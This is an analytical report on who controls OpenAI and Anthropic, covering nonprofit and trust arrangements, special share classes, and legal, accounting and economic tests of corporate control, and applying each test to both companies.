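# Who controls a frontier AI company: finding effective control when nonprofits, investors and managers overlap

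## What control of a company means, and how OpenAI and Anthropic are built

Control of a company is the power to decide what it does, including who runs it, what it sells, whom it borrows from and whether it merges with a rival. Share ownership gives outsiders a fair idea of who has that power at most companies, but not at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The founders of both companies wanted some protection against investors who might put profit ahead of safety, so they arranged for people other than investors to choose most or all of the directors. Both companies then raised tens of billions of dollars from investors. As a result, the people who appoint the directors, the people who stand to profit and the people who run the business are groups that partly overlap.

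### Shares, directors and duties

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It usually carries a vote, mainly on who sits on the board of directors, and economic rights, meaning a claim on the company's profits and on the proceeds if the company is sold. Someone who holds 30% of a company's ordinary shares has 30% of the votes and 30% of the profits. But American company law lets a company separate votes from economic rights. Anthropic has issued shares that earn money but carry no vote, and a single share that elects most of the board but earns nothing.

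Directors make a company's largest decisions and oversee the people who make the rest. Anthropic described the usual chain of control in a 2023 post about its own governance. The directors choose the chief executive, who hires and manages the staff. Only shareholders can elect directors, remove them, or sue them for breaching their fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty. Many companies also pay directors partly in shares. Anthropic pointed out that these mechanisms push directors toward shareholders' financial interests.

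Lawyers can alter this chain in several ways. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so a state attorney general polices its directors. It may earn money but must spend it on its stated purpose. A nonprofit can also own or control a business, and the nonprofit's directors then take the shareholders' usual place at the top of the chain.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of those affected by the company, and a stated public purpose. It can pay all its profits to shareholders. Delaware, where most large American companies incorporate, requires this balancing but does not specify how much weight each interest gets, so the requirement mainly gives directors more discretion. For example, a PBC's board can reject a profitable product because it looks dangerous. But shareholders can decline to re-elect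 a board that does so, and the public, whose interests the board was protecting, has no vote.

The last form is the purpose trust. In any trust, trustees hold property and must use it as the trust's terms direct. Most trusts benefit particular people, such as a family's children, but a purpose trust pursues a goal. Anthropic uses one to hold the share that elects most of its directors.

### Legal control and effective control

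Legal control is the right, under a company's charter, its contracts or the law, to appoint its directors or decide its votes. Effective control is the practical ability to get the company's important decisions made or stopped, whoever holds the legal right. Usually the same people have both. But those with legal control can lack effective control when using their rights would harm them too much, or when they depend on the people they are supposed to oversee.

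A board that has lost confidence in its chief executive may never use its right to dismiss that person if the best engineers would also leave, the largest investor would hold back its next payment, and the directors get most of what they know about the business from the chief executive's own reports. Anyone who read only the company's charter would miss these constraints and conclude that the board was in charge.

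In *The Modern Corporation and Private Property* (1932), the lawyer Adolf Berle and the economist Gardiner Means examined who could actually choose the board of each of the 200 largest American companies outside finance. In many of them, shares were spread across so many small holders that no one's votes counted for much. Most holders signed a form letting someone else vote on their behalf. Managers ran the collection of these forms, so they in effect picked the directors who were meant to supervise them. Berle and Means classed 44% of the companies, with 58% of the group's combined wealth, as under management control. Another category covered control through a "legal device", such as non-voting shares or a trust that holds votes, which let people control a company with little money invested in it.

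On paper, OpenAI and Anthropic belong in the legal-device category. A few of their investors are among the largest companies in the world, unlike the scattered, powerless shareholders Berle and Means described, but special rights keep those investors from choosing most of the directors. It is harder to establish whether the bodies that hold these rights really use them, or whether management has ended up in control here too.

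OpenAI's nonprofit board used its right to dismiss the chief executive in November 2023, when it removed Sam Altman, but he returned within days. In May 2025, Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* said the board could "in theory" dismiss him again, but that Altman had made this extremely unlikely because he now had a much tighter hold on the board. The only support the article gives is that nearly all of the board's members had changed since the dismissal. That is suggestive, but new directors can also be independent, and the turnover doesn't show how they would vote in a crisis.

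### OpenAI: from nonprofit to public benefit corporation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity". AGI is roughly AI that can do most of the work people do. A nonprofit cannot sell shares in itself, and training large AI models soon required more money than donors were likely to give.

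In 2019 OpenAI therefore created a for-profit subsidiary that capped investors' returns. The cap for the first investors was 100 times what they had put in. Any returns above the cap would go to the nonprofit, which also kept control of the subsidiary. Microsoft became by far the largest backer, with at least $13 billion invested or committed by the spring of 2025, according to Axios.

Investors disliked the caps, and Altman wanted both to remove them and to make the business independent of the nonprofit. Under a plan OpenAI announced in late 2024, the nonprofit would have given up control in return for a large block of shares. In May 2025 OpenAI decided to keep the nonprofit in charge, but it still planned to turn the business into a PBC without caps. By then tens of billions of dollars in new funding depended on some form of restructuring, and a round led by the Japanese investor SoftBank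 required it by the end of the year.

OpenAI could not complete the change on its own authority because its nonprofit is a charity, and the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had the power to object. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, said in May 2025 that she would check, among other things, that the nonprofit "retains appropriate control over the for-profit entity". In October OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general, and Jennings issued a statement that she did not object. These two documents, the restructuring agreements, set the officials' conditions for allowing the change. Under them, the nonprofit keeps the power to appoint the directors of the business, and a committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model.

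The restructuring took effect on October 28, 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a PBC with the same mission. At closing, OpenAI put the Foundation's stake at 26%, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft's at roughly 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also received a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The number of shares increases with the size of the rise.

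According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that a transaction at fair value would have left the Foundation with more than half of the company. Whether the Foundation gave up too much depends on how likely one thinks OpenAI was to dominate the economy, because the nonprofit's old claim on everything above the caps was worth an enormous amount in that case but little if OpenAI did only moderately well. OpenAI says the shares and the warrant together position the Foundation to be the largest single long-term beneficiary.

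The argument over price is about economic rights, though. The Foundation's legal control comes from special voting rights that only it holds, not from its 26% stake. These rights let it appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace any of them at any time. Fortune (2025) reported that the new form would give shareholders "a potentially more prominent voice" in governance, but that voice does not include choosing the board.

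This matters because the Foundation's percentage has almost certainly fallen since. OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026), published on February 27, announced $110 billion of new investment: $50 billion from Amazon and $30 billion each from SoftBank and the chipmaker Nvidia. By the end of March the round had grown to $122 billion, which valued the whole company at $852 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026). When a company issues new shares, existing shareholders who don't buy any end up owning a smaller fraction of the company. OpenAI said in February that the Foundation's stake was worth over $180 billion but gave no percentage. The company's value including the first $110 billion was $840 billion, which implies a stake of somewhat more than 21%. Calculating from the Foundation's earlier stake gives a similar result. If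 it still held 26% before the round and bought nothing in it, it would have about 22% afterward, and Microsoft would have about 23% on the same assumptions.

Those are estimates, and better figures are hard to find because a private company does not have to publish a list of its shareholders. A detailed list circulated in the spring of 2026, but The VC Corner's *OpenAI’s Cap Table Just Leaked. Here’s What’s Actually Inside* (2026) noted that it was labelled a reconstruction and "not an official disclosure". The list showed Altman with no shares, which fits Transformer's earlier report that he was not taking any in the new company. If that is right, any control Altman has over OpenAI does not come from owning shares.

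If OpenAI sold shares to the public, it would have to describe its ownership to buyers, which would provide official numbers. ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026) reported in June that the company had filed preliminary papers with the US securities regulator. But in September Altman ruled out a listing that year. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, quoted him on the work still to do on safety and on cooperation between industry and governments. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, reported the new date. The delay could hold up money from Amazon, since Bloomberg reported that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion depends on OpenAI either going public or reaching a technological milestone.

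In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI called the outcome of the restructuring the strongest representation of "mission-focused governance" in the industry. Some people in the nonprofit world doubt that the Foundation is a meaningfully separate body. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*, Orson Aguilar, a leader of a coalition of nonprofits that has followed the restructuring, asked whether it is a real foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Aguilar was asking about effective control, which the Foundation's voting rights do not establish. Altman sits on the Foundation's board, as do most of the directors the Foundation has appointed to OpenAI Group.

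### Anthropic: a company with a trust attached

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei and five others founded Anthropic in 2021 after leaving OpenAI. They set it up as a Delaware public benefit corporation, and it has never had a nonprofit parent. Its stated public purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity.

The founders did not think the PBC form was enough, and Anthropic's 2023 post explains why. Customers, workers and suppliers deal with a company directly, so they can bargain over how its conduct affects them. People who have no dealings with it, such as the neighbors of a polluting factory, cannot. The larger a company's effects on such outsiders, the worse it will serve everyone else if it answers only to its shareholders, and Anthropic expected these effects to be larger for AI than for any earlier technology. The PBC form allows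 directors to consider these effects but gives them no particular incentive to do so, because shareholders alone elect them. Anthropic concluded that it had to change who elects the directors.

In 2023, when it closed its third large funding round, Anthropic amended its charter to create a special share, Class T, and issued it to a new purpose trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. The Trust's power was to grow in stages until, within four years, it elected a majority of the board. Anthropic described the arrangement as an experiment and did not expect the Trust to involve itself in daily decisions or ordinary commercial strategy. It intended the Trust to consider rarer questions, such as whether the company's leaders have enough reason to check a new model for catastrophic risks before racing to release it. An override clause lets a large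 enough majority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

Anthropic added a second special share when it prepared to sell stock to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document American companies file before such a sale, describes the resulting structure. The Trust's Class T share elects a majority of the board and otherwise has no vote on general matters. A single Class F share, held by a company whose members are the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the votes on all matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Neither share has economic rights. Two other classes have those rights and are identical except that Class A shares have one vote each and Class N shares have none. The Class N holders are mainly Anthropic's business partners. (OpenAI also has Class N shares, but its Foundation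 uses them to appoint directors.) Employees receive a further class that votes only on a few limited matters.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, and opened 34% above the offering price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, which CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) called a record, ahead of the $75 billion that SpaceX had raised in June.

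Investors got very little control for their money. An investor who bought every Class A share would own a large part of Anthropic's future profits, but the co-founders could still outvote that investor in every general vote, and the Trust would still choose most of the board. The override clause determines whether investors could ever overcome these limits.

### Who appoints, who profits, who manages

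OpenAI and Anthropic have similar parts, arranged differently. At OpenAI, one body has the sole right to appoint directors and is also among the largest owners. Anthropic divides the votes between its co-founders, two of whom hold the top management posts, and a trust that has no share in the profits.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who appoints the directors | The Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can replace them at any time | The Trust elects a majority; shareholders elect the rest, with 50.1% of the votes in the co-founders' hands |
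| Who holds the economic stake | In October 2025: the Foundation 26%, Microsoft about 27%, employees and other investors 47%. New investment in 2026 has probably reduced the first two | Holders of Class A and Class N shares, including business partners and, since November 2026, the public. The Trust's and co-founders' special shares earn nothing |
| Who manages | Sam Altman, chief executive, who is also a director of both the Foundation and OpenAI Group | Dario Amodei, chief executive and a director, and Daniela Amodei, president and chair of the board |

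## Tests of control in law, accounting and economics

Judges, accountants and economists use different tests to decide who controls a company because they need the answer for different purposes. A judge may want to know whether a large shareholder could have forced through a deal at everyone else's expense. An accountant wants to know whose books should include the company's debts. Nobody designed these tests to find out who can stop the release of an AI model, and some of them give odd results for a company whose votes and profits belong to different people.

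### Delaware's controlling stockholder

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's definition affects them most directly. Legislators wrote it into section 144 of the state's corporation law in March 2025. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, a person or organization is a controlling stockholder (Delaware's word for shareholder) in any of these cases:

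- It has a majority of the votes of the stock "entitled to vote generally in the election of directors", or a majority of the votes in electing directors who together dominate the board.
- It has the right, "by contract or otherwise", to cause the election of nominees of its own choosing who make up most of the board.
- It has at least a third of the votes and also "power to exercise managerial authority" over the business, and the two together amount to the power of a majority holder.

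The votes of a person's affiliates and associates count toward that person's total. The only other way to qualify is as a "control group", which several people form if none of them is a controller individually but an agreement among them takes them over one of these thresholds.

The answer matters mainly when a controller does business with the company or gets a benefit from it that other shareholders do not share. Those shareholders may sue, and the statute gives the company two ways to protect the deal. It can get approval from a committee of at least two disinterested directors with the power to negotiate and reject the deal, or it can make the deal conditional on a vote of the disinterested shareholders. A controller who wants to buy out everyone else needs both approvals. Without the required approvals, the deal survives a challenge only if it is fair to the company and its shareholders.

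Before 2025 Delaware judges had no such definition and decided control case by case. In *How to Evaluate Non-Majority Control*, Laster (2026), who sits on Delaware's business court, argues that for most of a century American judges took a "functional" approach, considering anything that gave a person power over what the company did, including votes, jobs, contracts and past behavior. In 1912 the US Supreme Court found that the Union Pacific railroad controlled another company with a stake that began at 37.5%, partly because Union Pacific's president had also become that company's president. In the 1930s a Delaware judge found that Charles Guth controlled the candy maker Loft with only about 11% of its stock. Guth was its president, and the judge doubted that more than two of the directors would have dared to question him. Guth claimed that the board had let him develop Pepsi-Cola for himself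 (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), but the judge gave no weight to approval from a board Guth controlled.

From 2006 some Delaware judges took a more formal approach. They wanted proof that a shareholder controlled the board, gave little weight to anything except votes, and doubted that a stake below about 35% gave control. In 2013 a Delaware court dismissed a claim that a private equity firm controlled the restaurant company Morton's with 27.7% of the stock and two of ten board seats. A year later it rejected a claim that the investment firm KKR controlled a company it managed day to day, because the complaint did not show that KKR controlled the board.

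Other judges carried on as before. The most famous example is the 2024 *Tornetta* decision, which held that Elon Musk, with about 22% of Tesla's votes, controlled the company when its board agreed to his pay. Delaware's supreme court restored the pay package in December 2025. Bainbridge, in *A Course Correction for Controlling Shareholder Transactions*, warned that this line of cases could end with courts treating someone who owned no stock as a controller. Pollman and Will (2025) objected more narrowly that directors and officers already owe duties of loyalty, and that a court can already examine a deal closely if one of them has disabling influence over the board. They argued that also calling such a person a controlling stockholder mixes up two separate sets of duties.

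The legislature sided with the critics, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the amendments in February 2026, including their application to earlier deals, according to WilmerHale's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026). Laster wrote some of the functional decisions and so has a side in this argument, but the history seems to support Laster's view of what is new. The US Supreme Court twice refused in the 1930s to treat a third of the votes as a minimum for control, and Delaware's takeover statute presumes control at 20%.

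Neither Guth nor Musk would be a controlling stockholder under the new definition. Nor would anyone who dominates a company without owning shares in it, which matters for OpenAI because Altman apparently owns none. A contract counts only if it gives its holder the right to choose most of the board. In a 2020 case, a judge was willing to infer that investors with 25% of a mining business controlled it, because they had used contractual vetoes to push it into bankruptcy and then bought its assets cheaply. Such vetoes no longer make anyone a controlling stockholder under section 144, although an AI company's investors and computing suppliers might rely on similar ones.

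### Securities rules and the stock exchange

Federal securities law defines control much more loosely. A person has control if they can "direct or cause the direction of" a company's management and policies, whether through votes, "by contract, or otherwise" (quoted in Securities Lawyer 101's *What Is a Control Person?*). The definition requires no minimum stake, so a chief executive who owns no shares can qualify. Several people can also have control at once.

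Anyone who qualifies as a controller becomes an affiliate of the company and faces limits on selling its shares to the public. Over three months, an affiliate of a listed company can generally sell no more than 1% of the shares outstanding or the average weekly trading volume, whichever is higher. A controller can also be liable when the company breaks securities law. The definition is broad because regulators wanted these rules to reach whoever was really responsible, even if that person had arranged to hold no office and few votes.

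Who meets this definition of control is often debatable. *Disclaimer of control*, a rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, lets a company formally deny that someone controls it when there is reasonable doubt, provided it states the important facts relevant to the question. Those facts can be more useful to outsiders than the denial. A founder and a trust can also both meet the definition if both have power over a company's policies, and its wording doesn't indicate which would win a dispute.

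In US rules on foreign investment, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Control* explicitly covers power "whether or not exercised", including power from a "dominant minority" of the votes. Other definitions leave it to interpretation whether unused power counts. Under the US rules, a foreign investor can't escape review by promising to be passive while keeping rights that would let it intervene. This is sensible for screening, but it can only establish that an investor could direct a company, and an unused power may be weaker than it looks.

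Nasdaq uses a more mechanical test, under which a listed company is a "controlled company" if one individual, group or other company holds more than 50% of the voting power for the election of directors. A controlled company does not need a majority of independent directors or fully independent committees for pay and board nominations. The theory is that minority shareholders knew the company was controlled when they bought their shares.

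Anthropic says it is a controlled company. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters story from October 2026, attributes that status to the Trust's power over the board. Anthropic has used Nasdaq's exemption for controlled companies to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating and governance committee. The Trust, which Anthropic created as an independent check, has therefore made it easier for a co-founder to help choose directors. The exemption applies regardless of why a controller exists or whether it is independent of management.

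### Degrees of influence in merger law

Competition authorities mostly want to know whether a deal has changed who controls a company, so they apply their definitions of control when someone buys a stake or signs a contract. They also recognize different degrees of control.

Under the EU's Merger Regulation, control means "the possibility of exercising decisive influence" over a business, through rights, contracts or any other means. There is no minimum shareholding. A shareholder with 40% can have sole control if turnout at past meetings suggests that 40% will usually be a majority of the votes cast. Two shareholders have joint control if each can block the company's main commercial decisions, such as its budget, its business plan or the choice of its top managers. The European Commission does not normally count vetoes over changes to the charter or the closure of the business, because minority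 investors often get those just to protect their money. Whoever gains control through a deal must notify the Commission and wait for clearance if the companies' sales are large enough.

The United Kingdom's threshold is lower. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, the Competition and Markets Authority can review a deal that leaves one company able "materially to influence the policy" of another. Its guidance treats a stake above 25% as likely to give material influence, but it may examine any stake of 15% or more, and occasionally a smaller one. Board seats, expertise and commercial ties can be decisive. The Act recognizes two levels above material influence: the practical ability to control policy and an outright controlling interest. A move to a higher level can justify a new review.

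A buyer can gain influence over a company with a small minority stake. In 2006, BSkyB bought 17.9% of ITV, a rival broadcaster. British companies need 75% of the votes cast to pass certain important resolutions, so a bloc with more than a quarter of the votes cast can stop them. BSkyB's 17.9% would be more than a quarter of the votes cast whenever turnout was below about 72%. The UK's competition authorities found that BSkyB had material influence over ITV and required it to sell most of the stake.

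Regulators have used these tests to examine the AI investments of Microsoft, Amazon and Google. A finding of material influence would mean that an investor can affect what a company does, which is well short of effective control. For example, BSkyB could probably have blocked ITV from raising money in certain ways, but it could not have chosen ITV's chief executive.

### Who puts the company on its books

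Accountants usually start from votes. A company that holds more than half the votes in another consolidates it, which means adding the other company's assets, debts, revenue and losses to its own in a single set of accounts. The energy company Enron exposed the weakness of that approach by keeping debts off its books in entities that other people nominally owned.

US standard-setters responded in 2003 with rules for the variable interest entity. Roughly speaking, this is an entity whose shareholders have put in too little money to support it, or who as a group lack the powers and risks that owners normally have. The rules at first concentrated on who would bear most of the losses. Since a revision in 2009, a company must consolidate a variable interest entity if it meets both of these conditions:

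- It has the power to direct the activities that most affect the entity's economic performance.
- It has an obligation to absorb losses, or a right to receive benefits, that could be significant to the entity.

At most one company can meet the test, and sometimes none does.

Anthropic may well be a variable interest entity, because the Trust, which elects most of its board, has no money at risk. The Trust has a good claim to meet the condition about power, since the directors it elects can replace the managers, but it fails the economic condition because its share earns and loses nothing. Amazon and Google have investments large enough to matter, but they do not choose the board. So probably no one consolidates Anthropic, but that doesn't mean no one controls it. The accounting rules require a party to have both power and money at stake because they are meant to reveal hidden financial exposure,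 and Anthropic's founders deliberately gave the two to different parties.

The Foundation, by contrast, chooses all of OpenAI Group's directors and owns a large stake, so it would meet both conditions. Nonprofits are exempt from this test, however, and use the ordinary one based on votes. Accountants also have a weaker category called significant influence, which they presume when a company holds at least 20% of the votes in another. A company with significant influence records its share of the other company's profit or loss without consolidating it, as Microsoft has done with its stake in OpenAI.

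### Following chains of ownership

A company's largest shareholder is often another company, so a list of direct shareholders may not show who controls it. *Corporate Ownership Around the World* (1999), by the economists Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer, traced the ultimate owners of the 20 largest listed companies in each of 27 rich economies. It counted a shareholder as controlling a company if the shareholder held more than 20% of the votes, directly and indirectly combined.

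Suppose a family has 30% of the votes in company A, and A has 25% of the votes in company B. Both stakes are over the threshold, so the family controls A and, through A's votes, counts as B's ultimate owner. If every share carries the same vote and the same profit, the family's claim on B's profits is only 7.5% (30% of 25%), and the gap between its control and its share of profits widens in longer chains.

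By this method, only 36% of the companies had no controlling shareholder. Families controlled 30% and states 18%. About 80% of the largest companies in the United States were widely held, but few other countries fit Berle and Means's 1932 account of powerless shareholders.

The 20% line is a judgment about how many votes are usually enough for control, and crossing it has no legal consequence. A harder problem for AI companies is that the method depends on the chain of shareholdings ending in an owner. OpenAI Group's chain leads to the Foundation and stops there, because a nonprofit has no shareholders. La Porta and his co-authors put cases like voting trusts into a "miscellaneous" category, which was reasonable when such cases were rare. To trace control further, a researcher has to look at who chooses the board members rather than who owns the shares.

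### Counting decisive votes

A holder's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power over the result. The lawyer John Banzhaf made this point in *Weighted Voting Doesn't Work* (1965), an attack on local governments that gave their members different numbers of votes. In 1964 the six supervisors of Nassau County, New York, had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a motion needed 58 of the 115. Any two of the three largest holders could pass a motion, but one of them could not pass it even with the support of all three smaller holders. The supervisor with 21 votes, about 18% of the total, therefore had no power to change the result.

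The Banzhaf index measures this numerically. A coalition wins if it has enough votes, and a holder is decisive in a winning coalition if the coalition would lose without that holder. If holder *i* is decisive in *b*<sub>i</sub> of all possible winning coalitions, the index for *i* is *b*<sub>i</sub> divided by the sum of these counts for all holders.

If A has 50 of a company's votes, B has 49 and C has 1, and a motion needs more than 50 to pass, none of them can pass it alone.

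| Coalition | Votes | Result | Decisive holders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | 99 | Wins | A and B |
| A and C | 51 | Wins | A and C |
| B and C | 50 | Loses | None |
| A, B and C | 100 | Wins | A |

A is decisive in three winning coalitions, and B and C in one each, so the index is 60% for A and 20% each for B and C. C has one forty-ninth as many votes as B but the same power, because either of them can give A the votes it needs and neither can win without A. If A buys a single vote from B, A can win alone, so its index rises to 100% and the others fall to zero.

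Class F's 50.1% puts Anthropic's co-founders just over that line, so in a general vote of shareholders their company's index is 100%.

The same reasoning explains why a 20% holder can dominate a company with scattered shareholders. Suppose the other 80% belongs to 800 people with 0.1% each, who vote as if tossing coins. The large holder decides the outcome whenever between 301 and 500 of them vote yes, which is almost certain with 800 coin tosses. In practice, many shareholders follow the board's recommendation or the same paid adviser, and the large holder may then lose to a bloc whose members the index treats as voting independently.

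A similar difficulty arises on boards. If a trust chose four of a board's seven directors, those four have a combined index of 100% when they always vote together. If all seven directors decide independently, each has an index of one-seventh. Which calculation is right depends on how the directors behave, which the index doesn't measure.

### What the tests say about the two companies

Applied to OpenAI and Anthropic, the tests other than Delaware's give these answers. Several involve some judgment.

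| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US securities definition | The Foundation; arguably Altman too, as chief executive | The Trust and the founders' company; arguably Dario and Daniela Amodei individually |
| Nasdaq's controlled company | Not listed, but would qualify through the Foundation | Yes |
| EU decisive influence | The Foundation | Most clearly the Trust, through the board. The founders' votes on charter changes would not normally be enough |
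| Variable interest entity | Nonprofits are exempt; the Foundation would meet both conditions | Probably no one |
| Ownership tracing | The chain stops at the Foundation | The chain splits between the Trust and the co-founders |
| Banzhaf index | The Foundation has 100% in appointing directors | The founders' company has 100% in general votes; the Trust has 100% in electing its own directors |

Under Delaware's definition, the OpenAI Foundation is a controlling stockholder of OpenAI Group because it has the right to elect most of the board. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) describes the Foundation's board as having "the sole power and authority" to appoint OpenAI Group's directors. The Foundation would remain a controlling stockholder however far its stake fell, as long as it kept its Class N shares. Microsoft is not a controlling stockholder, because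 it has less than a third of the shares and no right to choose most of the board.

However, the definition applies to the Foundation as a legal entity, regardless of who runs it. That creates a problem if the Foundation and OpenAI Group make a deal with each other. To protect the deal through its board, OpenAI Group would need a committee of directors who have no material relationship with the Foundation, but most of its directors also sit on the Foundation's board.

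Anthropic's Trust is a controlling stockholder on any reading, because its Class T share lets it elect most of the directors. Its lack of economic rights makes no difference, since the test in section 144 is based only on votes, rights to choose directors and managerial power.

Whether the founders' company is a second controller depends on the meaning of "generally". According to Anthropic, Class F has 50.1% of the vote for every director except those the Trust elects. On a literal reading, that makes it a majority of the stock "entitled to vote generally in the election of directors". Lawyers commonly use such phrases to separate ordinary voting stock from special shares that elect particular directors. Under that usage, Class F is ordinary voting stock and the Trust's share is special, so the founders' company would qualify as a controller.

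The opposing argument is that stockholders do not vote "generally" in electing a board if they cannot vote on most of its seats. The statute has separate wording for companies where different classes of stock elect different directors, which defines the controller as whoever elects the majority. On this view, only the Trust qualifies. The founders would not qualify through the Amodeis' management jobs either, because the rule that combines a third of the votes with managerial power uses the same phrase, "entitled to vote generally".

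The literal reading seems better, because "or" joins the two descriptions of a voting majority and nothing in section 144 limits a company to one controller. Anthropic therefore probably has two controllers under the statute. But Class F dates only from the November 2026 share sale, and no court has ruled on the question. The two would not count as a control group, because that term covers only people who are not already controllers.

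Section 144 does not determine which of the two would prevail in a dispute. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the founders would. He expects them to "largely run Anthropic indefinitely", and they can overrule the Trust if the employees join them. His judgment is about effective control and rests on terms of the special shares that are not part of the Delaware definition.

The practical difference between the two readings is fairly small. If the founders' company is a controller, a deal between it and Anthropic needs approval from a committee with power to reject it, approval from disinterested shareholders, or proof that it is fair. If it is not, the Amodeis are still directors, and a deal that benefits them needs approval from disinterested directors or shareholders, or the same proof. Section 144 matters even less for the Trust, because a body with no claim on the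 profits has few ways to enrich itself. A decision to release a dangerous model, or to hold one back, would usually fall outside these rules, since it is not a deal with a controller.

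## The power to appoint and remove directors

A board of directors can stop the release of an AI model or dismiss the executive who approved it. OpenAI and Anthropic both rely mainly on the choice of directors to keep the business tied to its mission, so there is a strong case that whoever chooses the directors controls the company.

### Why choosing directors might be enough

A board can replace the chief executive, who can replace everyone else on the staff. Someone who can replace the board can therefore change how the company behaves on almost any subject, given enough time. The power affects directors even when nobody uses it, because those who want to keep their seats have reason to consider the views of whoever elects them. This is why Berle and Means looked for control by asking who could choose the board.

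Anthropic argued in its 2023 post that the Trust was in effect "a different kind of stockholder". It expected its board, not the trustees, to make the most consequential decisions about AI, but most directors would be accountable to the Trust as well as to investors.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware took a similar view of OpenAI when they made the Foundation's power to appoint directors a condition of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign that had objected to OpenAI's earlier plan to end the nonprofit's control, points out that this also gives the attorneys general more power. They supervise charities, and the Foundation's directors must use their power over appointments to serve the charity's mission. The attorneys general could therefore intervene if the Foundation appointed, or failed to remove, someone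 who undermined that mission.

### OpenAI's Class N shares

The Foundation holds common shares and Class N shares in OpenAI Group. The common shares were a 26% stake at the restructuring and are probably nearer 22% now. Bracy and Aguilar (2026) warned in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its whole stake and still control the board. That is correct, because only the Class N shares carry the right to appoint directors.

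Bracy and Aguilar described this as a risk that investors should know about, since the Foundation must put its mission ahead of the share price. It also protects the mission, because the Foundation can sell shares to pay for grants without giving up its power to choose directors.

California's memorandum gives the Foundation's board the "sole" power to appoint OpenAI Group's directors and "the power" to remove them, but doesn't call the removal power "sole". According to Not For Private Gain, which also drew on OpenAI's corporate filings, shareholders can remove a director by a two-thirds vote. Shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve-month period.

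The Foundation's common shares help it protect directors from removal. Suppose removal requires two-thirds of all votes and each common share has one vote. If the Foundation had a 26% stake, removing a director it supported would take about 90% of the other votes (67 out of 74). With a 22% stake, it would take about 85%. If the Foundation sold all its common shares, two-thirds would be enough. A sale would therefore leave its power to appoint directors unchanged but make those directors easier for investors to remove. On the same assumptions, Microsoft's stake is large enough that the other investors could not remove a director over the Foundation's opposition without Microsoft's support.

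Shareholders who remove a director cannot choose the replacement. On a board of nine, they could dismiss three directors in a year, and the Foundation would fill all three seats. Not For Private Gain still argues that the provision weakens the Foundation's control, because investors could use it against directors who seem too devoted to the mission. The provision probably does weaken that control, but only slightly, given how many investors would have to agree to a removal.

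The restructuring agreements also limit whom the Foundation can appoint. Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, meaning they do not work for the company and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. OpenAI Group's board decides who meets this standard, so current directors have some influence over who serves with them.

### Anthropic's Class T share and its seven seats

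Anthropic's founders planned something like the Trust from early on. The company's first investment documents, from 2021, provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee" that would elect its first director in 2023. By then Anthropic had redesigned the committee as the Trust.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, by Anthropic's outside lawyers Morley, Berger and Simmerman, describes how the Trust's power was meant to grow. The Trust would elect one of the company's five directors at first, then two, and eventually three, with each increase coming after a set time or when Anthropic had raised a set amount of money. A comment on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation* quotes the charter's deadline for the last step, which was the earlier of May 24, 2027 and eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. The commenter thought the Trust probably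 had its three seats already, because Anthropic had passed $6 billion. But the eight months started only when the board made its determination, so the existing directors had some say over the timing.

The Trust gained its board majority in April 2026, when the drug company executive Vas Narasimhan joined. By then the board had seven seats, and the Trust could fill four of them. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) used the charter to work out who had elected each director as of October 7, before the company sold shares to the public.

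| Director | Position | Elected by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | Chief executive of Anthropic | Common shareholders |
| Daniela Amodei | President of Anthropic and chair of the board | Common shareholders |
| Yasmin Razavi | Holder of the investors' seat | Preferred shareholders, meaning investors from the private funding rounds |
| Reed Hastings | Co-founder of Netflix | The Trust |
| Vas Narasimhan | Chief executive of Novartis | The Trust |
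| Chris Liddell | Former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors | The Trust, by inference |
| Vacant | Jay Kreps held this seat until May 2026 | The Trust |

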